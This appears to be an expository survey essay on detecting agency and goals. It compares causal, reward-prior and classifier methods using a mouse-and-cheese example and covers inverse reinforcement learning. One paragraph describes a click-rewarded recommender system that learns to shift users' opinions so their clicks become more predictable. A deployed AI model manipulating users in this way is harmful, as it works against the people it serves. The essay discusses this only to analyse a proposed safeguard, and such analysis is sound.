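If the mouse tries to go right, it can get the cheese in two ways. Either it ends up on the right and the cheese is there, or it slips to the left and the cheese is there. The probability of getting the cheese is therefore

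$$pq + (1-p)(1-q).$$

Kenton and colleagues set $p$ to 0.75 and $q$ to 0.9, which gives $0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$. Trying to go left succeeds with the remaining probability, 0.30. The table shows the results for some other values of $p$ and $q$.

| $p$ | $q$ | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
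| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

Setting $q$ to 0.1 swaps the two probabilities, so a mouse seeking the cheese will change its policy once it has learned where the cheese now tends to be. This gives an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$. The mouse will also change its policy if the cheese is left alone but the ice is made so slippery that $p$ drops to 0.25, because the best way to reach the right-hand square is now to try to go left. This gives an arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$.

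The last two rows show how an experimenter could miss the mouse's adaptation. Changing $p$ and $q$ together can leave the best policy unchanged, so the experimenter should change one mechanism at a time. Lowering $q$ only to 0.6 also leaves the best policy unchanged, so each change has to be large enough to alter which policy is best.

Kenton and colleagues present this as an advantage over the method of Orseau and colleagues, which depends on whether a goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour. In such a small world, "always try right" is already about as short as a description can be. A version of the reward-prior account that compares goals with a random policy has a similar limit. The mouse has only two deterministic policies, so a random choice between them produces the observed one with probability 0.5, and seeing it can at most double the odds that the mouse has a goal. Changing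 $q$ and watching the mouse again provides evidence that was not in the original policy.

### Which arrows are terminal?

The mouse adapts both to the ice and to the cheese, but it seems to care about its position only as a way of getting the cheese. To capture this, Kenton and colleagues mark some arrows between mechanisms as terminal. Take any two variables $W$ and $V$. An arrow from $\tilde{W}$ to $\tilde{V}$ is terminal if it meets two conditions:

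- $\tilde{V}$ still responds to changes in $\tilde{W}$ when $W$ no longer affects anything downstream.
- $\tilde{V}$ no longer responds to changes in $\tilde{W}$ when $V$ no longer affects anything downstream.

The cuts have to be lasting changes, so that the system can learn about them.

We can first test the arrow from $\tilde{X}$ to $\tilde{D}$ by cutting the link from position to cheese, so that in every episode a coin flip decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, wherever it ends up. Both directions then succeed with probability 0.5, however slippery the ice is. Once the mouse has learned this, it has no reason to respond to a change in $p$. The arrow fails the first condition, so it isn't terminal.

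The arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{D}$ meets the first condition because nothing in the model is downstream of $U$, so there is nothing to cut. For the second condition, suppose that a moving floor carries the mouse to a random square whichever way it tries to go. The mouse's choice now makes no difference, so it doesn't respond when the cheese moves, assuming it doesn't switch between equally good policies for no reason. The arrow therefore meets both conditions and is terminal.

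The terminal arrows determine the labels. $D$ is a decision because a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism. $U$ is a utility, something the agent cares about for its own sake, because a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. $X$'s mechanism has neither, so $X$ is an ordinary chance variable. In a larger model, terminal arrows also show which decisions belong with which utilities, and so how many agents there are.

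The second condition excludes changes unrelated to consequences. Suppose adjusting the cheese dispenser also warms the floor and melts some of the ice. Then changing $q$ changes $p$, and there is an arrow from $\tilde{U}$ to $\tilde{X}$. But the ice would melt even if the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, so the arrow isn't terminal and the ice doesn't count as making a decision.

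These tests can distinguish mice that behave the same on the original ice. Each mouse in the table below tries to go right when $p$ is 0.75 and $q$ is 0.9.

| What the mouse is after | Adapts to $p$ | Adapts to $q$ | Adapts to $p$ when a coin flip decides who gets cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | Yes | Yes | No |
| The right-hand square itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nothing (it always tries right) | No | No | No |

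For the second mouse, the arrow from $\tilde{X}$ is terminal and $X$ is the utility. The third mouse is not an agent.

A mouse that simply enjoyed trying to go right would behave like the third one, and would not count as an agent either. This is how the causal account avoids the triviality problem. A reward tailored to the system's own actions never produces an arrow between mechanisms, because no change in the consequences makes a different action better. The price is that the definition ignores anyone who values an action for its own sake, such as a person who keeps a promise whatever comes of it. (Adding a variable could change this. If the model separated the mouse's choice from the movement of its legs, a mouse that enjoyed the movement might adapt to a change in how its choices moved its legs.)

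The labels also don't show whether an agent seeks or avoids an outcome. A mouse that avoids cheese has the same graph as one that seeks it, because both adapt to the same changes, though with every move reversed. Telling them apart requires looking at their policies.

Kenton and colleagues also use mechanism arrows to question a proposal for safer content recommendation. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may learn to push users towards opinions that make their clicks easier to predict. Under the proposal, the system would instead be rewarded for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so it would gain nothing by changing them. But suppose the developers fitted that model to past click data. If people started to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the model, and then the system's policy. The policy therefore adapts to how recommendations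 change people, which suggests that the system influences them in a goal-directed way. An ordinary causal graph looks the same whether or not the developers fitted the model this way.

### Arrows that run against time

Within an episode, the mouse chooses a direction, then arrives at a square, then gets the cheese or doesn't. The arrows between mechanisms point the other way, from the cheese and the position back to the choice. Kenton and colleagues see a close match with an idea of Scott Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Saving Time* (2021), Garrabrant describes agency as "time travel". In his view, an agent is a mechanism through which the future affects the past. The agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action, although the action comes first.

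Garrabrant removes the paradox by separating the consequences of a choice from an abstract model of them. The model comes before the choice, which comes before the real consequences, so causation doesn't have to run backwards in time.

Similarly, the cheese the mouse gets today has no effect on today's choice. That choice depends on $q$, a standing fact about where the cheese tends to be, which was already true in earlier episodes. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Over two rounds, each cause precedes its effect. The reward mechanism affects the first reward, which affects the policy in the second round. If we leave the first round's choice and reward out of the graph, this path becomes a single arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy. Merging the two rounds then gives the usual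 mechanised graph, in which that arrow points backward in time.

Garrabrant's agent has a model of the future, but the causal definition requires only that the policy respond, and doesn't specify how. A mouse that repeats whatever worked last time may have no model of the future, yet it counts as an agent because its policy will adapt to where the cheese is. The causal definition is therefore broader than both Garrabrant's and the idea of acting on an expectation, from which Kenton and colleagues started.

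### What makes a variable a mechanism?

The most serious objection, which MacDermott and colleagues raise, is that the definition doesn't specify where to draw the line between mechanisms and object-level variables, and the same causal model can contain an agent or not depending on where someone draws it.

Their example is the earlier mouse that can see the cheese. The mouse observes which side the cheese is on ($S$), but $S$ also sets how the payoff depends on the mouse's direction, because going right succeeds only if the cheese is on the right. A modeller could therefore treat $S$ as a mechanism. The mouse then goes right under one setting of the mechanism and left under the other, so its policy adapts and it is an agent. If the modeller instead treats $S$ as an ordinary observation, the mouse behaves in exactly the same way but has one unchanging policy, "go towards the cheese", and with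 no mechanisms in the model the method finds no agent.

In a discussion of this problem on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Kenton's co-author Tom Everitt replied that a repeated game provides a natural dividing line, as in the bandit example. $S$ takes a new value in each episode and the mouse responds to it within the episode, so $S$ is an object-level variable. The mechanisms are whatever stays the same from one episode to the next. To test whether this mouse is an agent, an experimenter would have to change something that lasts across episodes, for instance by rigging the floor to reverse the mouse's steps, as before. The mouse is an agent if it can learn to step away from the cheese it sees, rather than heading for it by a fixed reflex.

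This answer works when it is clear what an episode is, but often it isn't. Suppose a mouse needs a hundred trials to learn where the cheese tends to be. If each trial is an episode, the mouse's policy changes and it is an agent. But we could also treat all hundred trials as one episode, and assume the mouse has no memory of any previous set of trials. The mouse then has a fixed policy, "Start by going right, and switch if that keeps failing", which takes past trials as input and is the same wherever the cheese tends to be. A comment on the version of Kenton and colleagues' post on the discussion site LessWrong raises a similar problem. People can change their policy in the middle of an episode because of a single event, and others who know this will plan for it. The policy then responds directly to object-level events, which makes the two kinds of variable harder to distinguish.

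Ryan Carey, one of Hammond's co-authors, made a broader objection in the forum discussion. He argued that to apply the definition to a physical system, one has to know what counts as its policy and which causes of that policy count as representing its influence on the world. He asked whether a spinal reflex is a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than it showed how to identify them.

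Everitt answered that evolution would have produced different reflexes in a different world, so a spinal reflex is also the result of adaptation. He said the same of the ant, and compared both to a thermostat, which inherits its agency from its designers. He hoped to separate such cases from "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again, but said his ideas on this were only half developed.

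This reply keeps the verdict but applies it to a larger system that adapts, made up of the reflex and the evolution that produced it. The relevant experiment would be to run evolution again in another world. Everitt accepts that such experiments may be impractical, but he thinks they only need to be possible in principle, because the main value of the definition is to clarify concepts. That is a reasonable defence of a definition, but it means that anyone using the definition must decide which process of adaptation to consider and how long to give it.

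### A yes-or-no verdict

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the definition gives only a yes or a no, while agency seems to come in degrees. Suppose one mouse tries to go right 95% of the time when $q$ is 0.9 and 5% of the time when it is 0.1, while another does so 51% and 49% of the time. Both policies respond to the change in $q$, so the definition counts both mice as agents and doesn't distinguish between them.

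The same experiment could also measure how goal-directed each mouse is. In either setting, the first mouse gets the cheese with probability $0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.05 \times 0.3 = 0.68$, and the second with probability 0.504. Choosing at random would give 0.5 and the best policy gives 0.7, so the first mouse achieves 90% of the possible improvement over chance and the second only 2%. Adding this measure to the definition would require deciding which changes to test and how to weigh them, since a mouse might adapt well to moved cheese but not at all to slippery ice.

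The yes-or-no version is useful because it identifies what a system is sensitive to before anyone has to choose a scale. But it is too coarse for comparing systems, because a barely detectable response counts the same as a perfect one.

### Do the labels depend on the choice of variables?

Kenton and colleagues themselves point out that the labels depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a workshop builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. Three people could model this in three ways:

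| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If people started to measure temperature on a different scale, a thermometer's designer would draw a different blueprint. If the model leaves out the blueprint, it shows only that the thermometer changes, so the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out whether the thermometer is correct, the designer appears to aim at a certain kind of thermometer, so the thermometer becomes the utility. Likewise, the position of the mouse on the ice becomes the decision if the model leaves out $D$, and the utility if it leaves out $U$.

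The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A model that includes the critic's estimates contains two agents, because the actor aims for a high estimate while the critic aims for an accurate one. A coarser model with only the action, the resulting state and the reward contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

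*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) draws a more general conclusion from cases like these. It starts from four standard requirements: an agent has a boundary between it and its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. The paper argues that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a prior commitment, and it calls these commitments together a reference frame. For the boundary, it cites Niels Bohr's observation that a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it.

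They rely on Kenton and colleagues for the second requirement (the two papers share an author, Jonathan Richens). They claim that one plausible choice of variables may reveal an agent where another rules one out. The thermometer example doesn't show this, because all three models contain an agent and differ only in their labels. Zachary Kenton said in the forum discussion that he expects an agent to still be present under a coarser choice of variables, though he had no results to show this.

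The method misses an agent when the model leaves out everything the system affects. A model that contains only the blueprint, for example, has no utility in it, so the method can't find a decision. Kenton and colleagues say explicitly that the model must include either the utility or a variable on the causal path to it. Finding no agent in a small model is therefore much weaker evidence than finding one.

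This dependence on variables seems to limit the definition's scope without undermining it. The three models of the thermometer don't contradict each other, because each is used to answer a different question. In the first, the thermometer's mechanism is the way the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument, and in the second it is the distribution of thermometers that the workshop produces. Only the second mechanism should change when the temperature scale does. Two observers who agree on the variables and the interventions should get the same result from the same experiment, whereas two observers who give different prior weights to reward functions can disagree about the same hypothesis after seeing the same behaviour.

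Kenton and colleagues require that it be clear how to measure and change each variable, including its mechanism, and they advise against including variables that constrain each other logically. These conditions rule out many models but still leave more than one. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong for the choice of variables.

The argument about adaptation is a stronger objection. Abel and colleagues point out that one can regard a policy that responds to its inputs as adaptive, because its outputs change, or as fixed, because the same input always leads to the same output. The hundred trials raise the same problem, and here the two verdicts do conflict, since the same mouse with the same behaviour is an agent under one and not under the other. A claim that the mouse is an agent is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies what counts as an episode.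 "After a hundred trials with the cheese mostly on the left, it will have switched to going left" is a complete claim, and an experiment can test it.

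## What data does each account need?

A biologist with an hour of video of one mouse can apply the method of Orseau and colleagues. The video would not be enough for Xu and Rivera's measure, which requires knowing the mouse's response in every situation it could face, or for Kenton and colleagues' definition, which requires the biologist to change the mouse's environment and let it learn again.

### Scoring a system in its usual surroundings

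Orseau and colleagues work from a record of inputs and outputs, so the observer must already know where the system ends and its surroundings begin. The device side of their calculation takes little computation. For the triangle in the gridworld, it needs only a tally of how often each move followed each situation. The agent side takes more, because the observer has to work out the value of each move from each square separately for every goal on the list. This requires a model of the environment, which can be the true map or a weighted mixture of possible maps. Each goal adds one decision problem to solve, however short the run, so four balloons require solving four.

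Xu and Rivera need the system's whole policy. Researchers can often read a program's policy from a table or query the program in each state, but they would have to put an animal in every situation. Xu and Rivera also need example policies to train their classifier. A standard solver produced these quickly for their small random worlds. They also tried Taxi, a simulated taxi that collects and delivers a passenger, with 500 states and six actions. They judged exact solutions impractical for Taxi, so they trained 100 policies by trial and error, half on rewards for every state and half on rewards for about 1% of states. Training these examples took 10,000 episodes per policy, or a million in total.

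The classifiers learned to distinguish the two kinds of policy. But when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in policies trained on Taxi's normal reward, so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the scores stayed about the same. A larger training set would not necessarily help, because the labels would still come from the sampling methods.

### Testing for every possible arrow

Kenton and colleagues replace the list of goals with a series of experiments. The first step, leave-one-out causal discovery, applies the usual test for an arrow to every ordered pair of variables. The experimenter changes the first variable, holds all the others except the second fixed, and checks whether the second responds. A response under any setting of the other variables is enough to draw an arrow, but the experimenter has to try every setting to conclude that there is none.

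The mouse on the ice has three object-level variables and three mechanisms, which makes 30 ordered pairs. Because the test treats both kinds of variable alike, it can reveal that the experimenter divided the episodes wrongly. For example, if the mouse changes its policy in the middle of an episode because of one bad slip, the test finds an arrow from an object-level variable to a mechanism. The model doesn't allow such an arrow, so the algorithm stops with an error.

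The next step is to label the arrows between mechanisms by checking the two conditions for a terminal arrow. An arrow is provisionally labelled terminal if it meets the first condition under some setting of the other mechanisms. It loses the label if it fails the second condition under any setting.

Identifying the decisions and utilities from these labels requires no further data. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other decisions and utilities.

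### When does the procedure give the right answer?

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and agents if the system meets five assumptions:

1. Agents form separate clusters. If one links each decision to those of the same agent's utilities that it affects, every connected cluster contains all the decisions and utilities of exactly one agent, with at least one of each.
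2. Whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes, every agent responds optimally to the new situation and to the other agents.
3. Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never switch between equally good policies for no reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows leading into them.
5. The experimenter can make each variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof relies on the fourth assumption to show that the procedure never mistakes an ordinary variable for a decision, so anyone who doubts the assumption can also doubt that result. For example, natural selection adapts finches' beaks to the seeds around them. In a model that contains beak shape and survival, the procedure would probably identify beak shape as a decision. Anyone who thinks no agent was involved has to reject the assumption for this case.

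The second assumption is too strong for real animals and most software. Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the procedure still finds a decision, though it may also find false ones. The model must include the utility or a variable on the causal path to it, the agent must care about that variable enough for it to affect the policy, and the experimenter's changes must alter the best policy in a way the agent can respond to.

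Some evidence suggests that imperfect agents' decisions can be informative. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) studies the reverse problem, in which an experimenter knows what an agent wants and tries to discover how hidden variables in its environment affect each other. The experimenter changes the hidden variables and observes only the agent's decision. In simulations with two such variables, this method recovered the causal structure with high accuracy even when the agents were allowed fairly large mistakes.

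### Two cases it gets wrong

Kenton and colleagues give two examples in which the first assumption fails. In both, they believe the procedure finds the right arrows between mechanisms but produces the wrong conclusion from them, so more data would not help.

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences it can't observe directly, so it tries to infer them from what the human does. Because both pursue the same outcome, terminal arrows connect that outcome to the decisions of both, and the procedure identifies only a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to distinguish the two by checking whether the policies behind different decisions depend on each other in a loop.

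The other failure occurs when an agent's decision affects its utility only through somebody else's policy. Suppose a farmer scatters grain in one of two fields each morning, and birds choose a field before they can see the grain. The birds also eat slugs, and the farmer wants the slugs gone from the north field. Today's grain has no effect on where the birds land today, but if the farmer always uses the north field, the birds will learn to go there.

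The procedure misses the farmer's decision because it holds all other mechanisms fixed, including the birds' policy. With that policy fixed, nothing the farmer does affects the slugs, so the farmer has no reason to adapt. The procedure labels both the grain and the slugs as chance variables.

### How many experiments does the mouse need?

The fifth assumption allows the experimenter to rebuild the mouse's world. The floor can take the mouse to the side it tries to reach, to the opposite side, always to the left, or always to the right. The cheese can be on the left square, the right square, both or neither. That makes $4 \times 4 = 16$ deterministic worlds, and the table shows the best direction in each.

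| Floor | Cheese right | Cheese left | Cheese on both | No cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the mouse's choice | Right | Left | Tie | Tie |
| Reverses the choice | Left | Right | Tie | Tie |
| Always puts it on the left | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Always puts it on the right | Tie | Tie | Tie | Tie |

The mouse has a strict preference in only four of the 16 worlds, and three of those are enough to find both arrows into its policy. The experimenter can start with the cheese on the right and a floor that follows the mouse's choice, then move the cheese, then put it back and reverse the floor.

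The 12 ties are useful for labelling the arrows. They fill exactly the bottom two rows, which are the worlds where the mouse's choice makes no difference, and the last two columns, which are the worlds where its position makes no difference.

The main difficulty in collecting this data is the time it takes. If the mouse takes 100 trials to adapt to each world and the experimenter then watches 100 more, all 16 worlds take 3,200 trials. A program that stops learning after training needs a separate training run for each world.

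Longer causal chains make the arrows much harder to find. With ten binary links between the decision and the payoff, there are $4^{10}$ worlds, or about a million, and the agent has a strict preference in only $2^{10} = 1024$ of them. An experimenter who already knows the chain could find all the arrows with eleven worlds by reversing one link at a time. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-out testing is not the most efficient method, but faster methods usually need more assumptions.

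### What does it mean if nothing happens?

The many ties also make it easy to overlook an agent. For example, a perfectly rational mouse might go right whenever it is indifferent. There are 48 pairs of worlds that differ only in the floor or only in the cheese, and this mouse behaves differently in the two worlds of only 12 pairs. An experimenter who picked a pair at random would have a 75% chance of seeing no response.

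Making the changes gradual doesn't solve this. When the mouse slips with probability $1-p$ and the cheese is on the right with probability $q$, trying to go right is better than trying to go left by

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

With $p$ at 0.75, lowering $q$ from 0.9 to 0.6 shrinks the advantage of going right from 0.4 to 0.1, but an optimal mouse still goes right every time. A mouse that always goes right out of habit does the same, so this experiment can't distinguish the two.

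In general, a lack of response counts against agency only to the extent that an agent would probably have responded. Judging this requires some idea of what the system might want, which is the same kind of guess the reward-prior account starts from. A positive result, in which the policy changes but stops changing once the experimenter cuts off the policy's effects, doesn't require guessing the goal in advance.

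### Why watching one environment leaves the goal open

The reward-prior account needs no experiments, but behaviour in one environment can be consistent with many goals. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates harmless ambiguity from ambiguity that matters. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, is harmless because it never changes what an agent does. Amin and Singh compare this to a change of units. Ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environment under study but to different behaviour elsewhere.

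In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$ and stays there. It may care only about $x$, or it may also get a smaller reward on another square, $y$, and pass through $y$ when this adds no steps. A different arrangement of walls can reveal that $y$ has some reward. If the agent then goes to $y$, 4 steps away, and stays there when $x$ is 11 steps away, and its discount factor is 0.8, the reward at $y$ must be at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, of the reward at $x$ (assuming no other square matters).

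Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how large the ambiguity can be. They assume an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions, so it takes better actions more often instead of always taking the best one. This is generous to the observer, because the frequencies indicate how much better one action is than another. Even so, one can pick any number $v(s)$ for each state $s$, and the reward

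$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

will produce exactly the policy $\pi$. Here $T$ gives the transition probabilities and $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus. In a world with 100 states, an observer who knows the policy perfectly is still left with 100 free numbers.

These differences matter when the environment changes. Suppose the mouse's reward can depend on both the direction it tries and the square where it ends up. When it tries to go right, one candidate reward gives it 1 if it arrives on the right and 0 if it slips. Another gives it 0 if it arrives and 3 if it slips. With $p$ at 0.75, both are worth 0.75 on average, so we can't tell them apart from the mouse's behaviour. If $p$ falls to 0.25, the first is worth 0.25 and the second 2.25.

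*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a general version. When the data depend only on such averages, for every reward there are other rewards that fit the original environment equally well and can take any value for actions whose effects have changed. Some environments reveal more about the reward than others, though. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first carries over to the second, but not the other way round. Even unlimited feedback in the second would leave the goal ambiguous.

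### How several environments narrow it down

Amin and Singh show that an observer who can design the environments can remove all the ambiguity that matters, provided that the agent behaves optimally and isn't simply indifferent. If there are eight squares, for example, the observer starts with a knockout tournament. In each pair of squares, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other one, and its choice reveals which it prefers. All the pairs in a round fit into a single environment, so the observer needs three environments to find the best square and three more to find the worst.

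The observer then offers the agent a choice on each remaining square. The agent can stay there permanently or take a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability $\alpha$ and to the best square otherwise. If the agent is indifferent when $\alpha$ is 0.3, the square is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each choice halves the range in which the indifference value of $\alpha$ can lie, so ten environments locate it to within a thousandth for all the squares at once. That makes 16 environments in total, and 1,024 squares would need only 30.

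Experimenters can rarely teleport a mouse between squares, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only move the walls of a 10-by-10 maze. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, testing 100 mazes with various settings of a standard method. Even with the best combination, the largest error on any square averaged more than 5. An algorithm then chose a series of mazes, each time picking the one that would rule out the most remaining possibilities for the rewards in the worst case. They prove that this needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

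*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) infers the unknown reward by adding a known reward to it, without changing the environment. In the paper's construction, a person in any state can stay there or leave for a reference state worth 0. If they stay despite a known penalty of 0.5, the state must be worth at least 0.5 to them. The observer adjusts the penalty or bonus in every state at once, so the number of tasks depends only on the precision required, not on the number of states.

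The guarantee fails if someone else picks the tasks, because they might set the same one every time. The observer could then predict the person's behaviour without knowing the reward, by expecting the person to keep doing the same thing. Predicting a system's behaviour can therefore be easier than identifying its reward. Amin and colleagues prove that, whatever the sequence of tasks, a suitable algorithm makes only a limited number of serious mistakes about what the person would do.

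Two environments are often enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. For the agents that Rolland and colleagues study, each environment has one unknown per state, and both sets of unknowns have to yield the same reward. This gives one equation for every combination of state and action. With three states and two actions, there are six equations and six unknowns. If five of the equations are independent, the only remaining freedom is to add the same constant to all rewards.

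Observing an agent in any number of environments can't reveal its preferences about things it can't affect, such as the weather. A mouse may prefer sunny days, but it can't act on this preference, so its behaviour doesn't show it. The causal account can't detect the preference either, because liking sunshine for its own sake wouldn't make the mouse adapt its policy when the amount of sunshine changed.

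A theoretical guarantee can also fail when the data contain small errors. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two environments. In one, actions have no effect on the next state, and in the other, one action in one state changes the odds by a small amount $\beta$. With perfect data, the reward can be identified up to a constant for any $\beta$ above zero. But when $\beta$ is small, a wrong reward fits the behaviour in both environments almost perfectly and leads to poor choices in a third. So the environments should differ in ways that give the agent a strong reason to behave differently, which the mouse experiments also needed.

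The latest work, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), presents algorithms that choose which environments to use when only a fixed set is available and demonstrations are hard to obtain. It proves bounds on how many demonstrations the algorithms need to learn a reward that carries over to new environments.

All these results assume that the system is optimising something. Amin and Singh point out that no number of experiments can rule out a constant reward. Still, varied environments can expose a system that doesn't adapt. Suppose a mouse keeps choosing right after someone swaps where left and right lead. If it is optimal and cares only about where it ends up, it must value both places equally. If it does the same for every pair of places, only a constant reward fits its behaviour. The goal hypothesis is then not useful, and the mouse would not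 count as an agent under the causal account either.

### Goals and mistakes

Much of the ambiguity returns without the assumption that the system chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), split the explanation of a policy into a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want it and choose well, or it may hate cheese and always choose the worst option. Preferring simple explanations barely helps, because the second explanation is only a few bits longer than the first. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the system's rationality that can't be inferred from its behaviour.

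Data from more environments doesn't help with this example, because the two mice would behave the same way in all of them. This is a serious problem for identifying the mouse's goal. It matters less for deciding whether the mouse is an agent, because both mice adapt to where the cheese is.

Less perverse irrationality can affect that question too. If the cheese moves to the left and a mouse keeps going right, the mouse may not care about cheese, or it may care but learn slowly. Watching for longer could settle which is true if the mouse eventually switches. If it never does, the experimenter has to decide how badly an animal can learn and still count as pursuing a goal.

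### Could someone find an agent just by watching?

Kenton and colleagues assume that experimental data are available and leave open when observational data would be enough. If a mechanism never varies, observational data can't show whether the policy would adapt if it did. But mechanisms sometimes vary without an experimenter. For example, a retailer may face more price-sensitive customers in some towns than in others. If the towns are otherwise alike, comparing the retailer's prices across them is almost as good as an experiment.

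Barns that keep cheese in different places may also differ in other ways. Suppose that in every barn in a region, the mice head for the side where the cheese usually is. They may have learned where to find it, but if the farmers all store cheese by the warmer wall, the mice may just like warmth. Moving the cheese to the cold wall would settle this, and finding a farmer who already keeps it there might too.

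Terminal arrows are harder to find this way, because they require cases where the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, or its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. Such cases probably rarely arise on their own. Kenton and colleagues mention Correa and Bareinboim's 2020 calculus for inferring the effects of lasting changes from observational data, but they don't apply it to finding agents.

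The table compares what the three methods need.

| | Orseau and colleagues | Xu and Rivera | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | One run | The whole policy | The policy after each change |
| Environment | A model of it | Its full transition structure | The means to change each mechanism |
| Other requirements | Weighted lists of goals and devices | Sampled rewards and policies trained on them | Time to adapt after each change |
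| Example of the cost | Four goals to solve in the gridworld | A million training episodes in Taxi | Up to 16 deterministic worlds for the mouse |
| Main risk | The right goal is not on the list | The classifier's labels don't track goal-directedness | The changes leave the best policy as it was |

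## Which systems do the two accounts classify differently?

### Where the accounts agree

Both accounts count an ordinary person as an agent. Suppose a woman walks to a railway station past 30 junctions, each with four exits, and always takes the shortest way. If an observer allows for 1,000 equally likely destinations, Orseau and colleagues' formula gives her route a probability of at least 1 in 31,000 under the agent hypothesis. Under a device hypothesis that treats every junction as a new situation, each exit has a probability of 1 in 4, so the whole route has a probability of about 1 in $10^{18}$.

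If someone tells a woman walking to the station that the trains have stopped for good and that buses now leave from the market square, she will turn round. The causal account therefore classifies her as an agent. Kenton and colleagues regard humans as perhaps the most typical agents, because people usually adapt once they know that the consequences of their actions have changed.

Under the causal account, whether a person counts as an agent depends on the model used. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler to keep his grass green. If his grass needed less water, he would probably water it less, so he counts as an agent. If the sprinkler broke, he would have no agency in a model that contained only the sprinkler and the grass, though he could still walk around his garden.

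The accounts also agree about simple chains of cause and effect. Suppose rain raises a river and the river turns a mill wheel. Making the wheel heavier changes how fast the wheel turns, but not how much the river rises after rain. No mechanism responds to any other, so Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds no agent. On the reward-prior account, a short rule predicts the river's level from the rainfall, and adding a goal would not improve the prediction.

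### The rock in the pipe

A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent on the causal account, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues argue that a method that considers only what a system actually does may wrongly call the rock an agent, since an agent trying to block the pipe would choose that size. But Orseau and colleagues also consider descriptions of a system as a device, and "it stays the same size" is a very simple description of that kind.

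To test the objection, suppose an observer measures the rock every day and sorts it into one of four sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock is that size every time. The observer considers four equally likely goals, each of which makes a different size the best. After $T$ days, the agent hypothesis gives the record a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{4(T+1)}.$$

If the observer uses the same kind of device average as in the gridworld, the device hypothesis gives it a probability of

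$$\frac{6}{(T+1)(T+2)(T+3)}.$$

After 10 days, these are about 1/44 and 1/286, so the odds are 6.5 to 1 in favour of an agent. After 100 days they are more than 400 to 1. Kenton and colleagues are therefore right about this version of the method. The method goes wrong because the device average includes every possible mixture of the four sizes, which gives a lot of weight to rocks that keep changing size.

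An observer who knows something about rocks would use a better list. Suppose it contains four equally likely devices, each of which stays one size apart from occasional errors. If the observer treats these errors like an agent's mistakes, the device hypothesis also gives the record a probability of about $1/(4(T+1))$, and the odds are even. If the observer is sure that rocks never change size, the probability is 1/4 and the odds favor the device hypothesis by $T+1$ to 1. Orseau and colleagues explicitly allow the prior to reflect the observer's background knowledge.

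The precise fit can still mislead the observer. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely sizes instead of four, and the observer thinks that an agent in a pipe would almost certainly want to block it. The agent hypothesis then predicts the exact size, while the device hypothesis gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. Measuring the rock again doesn't help, because both hypotheses predict that its size will stay the same. The observer would have to know why the fit is unsurprising, for example because smaller rocks wash straight through the pipe. Widening the pipe distinguishes the two hypotheses without this knowledge.

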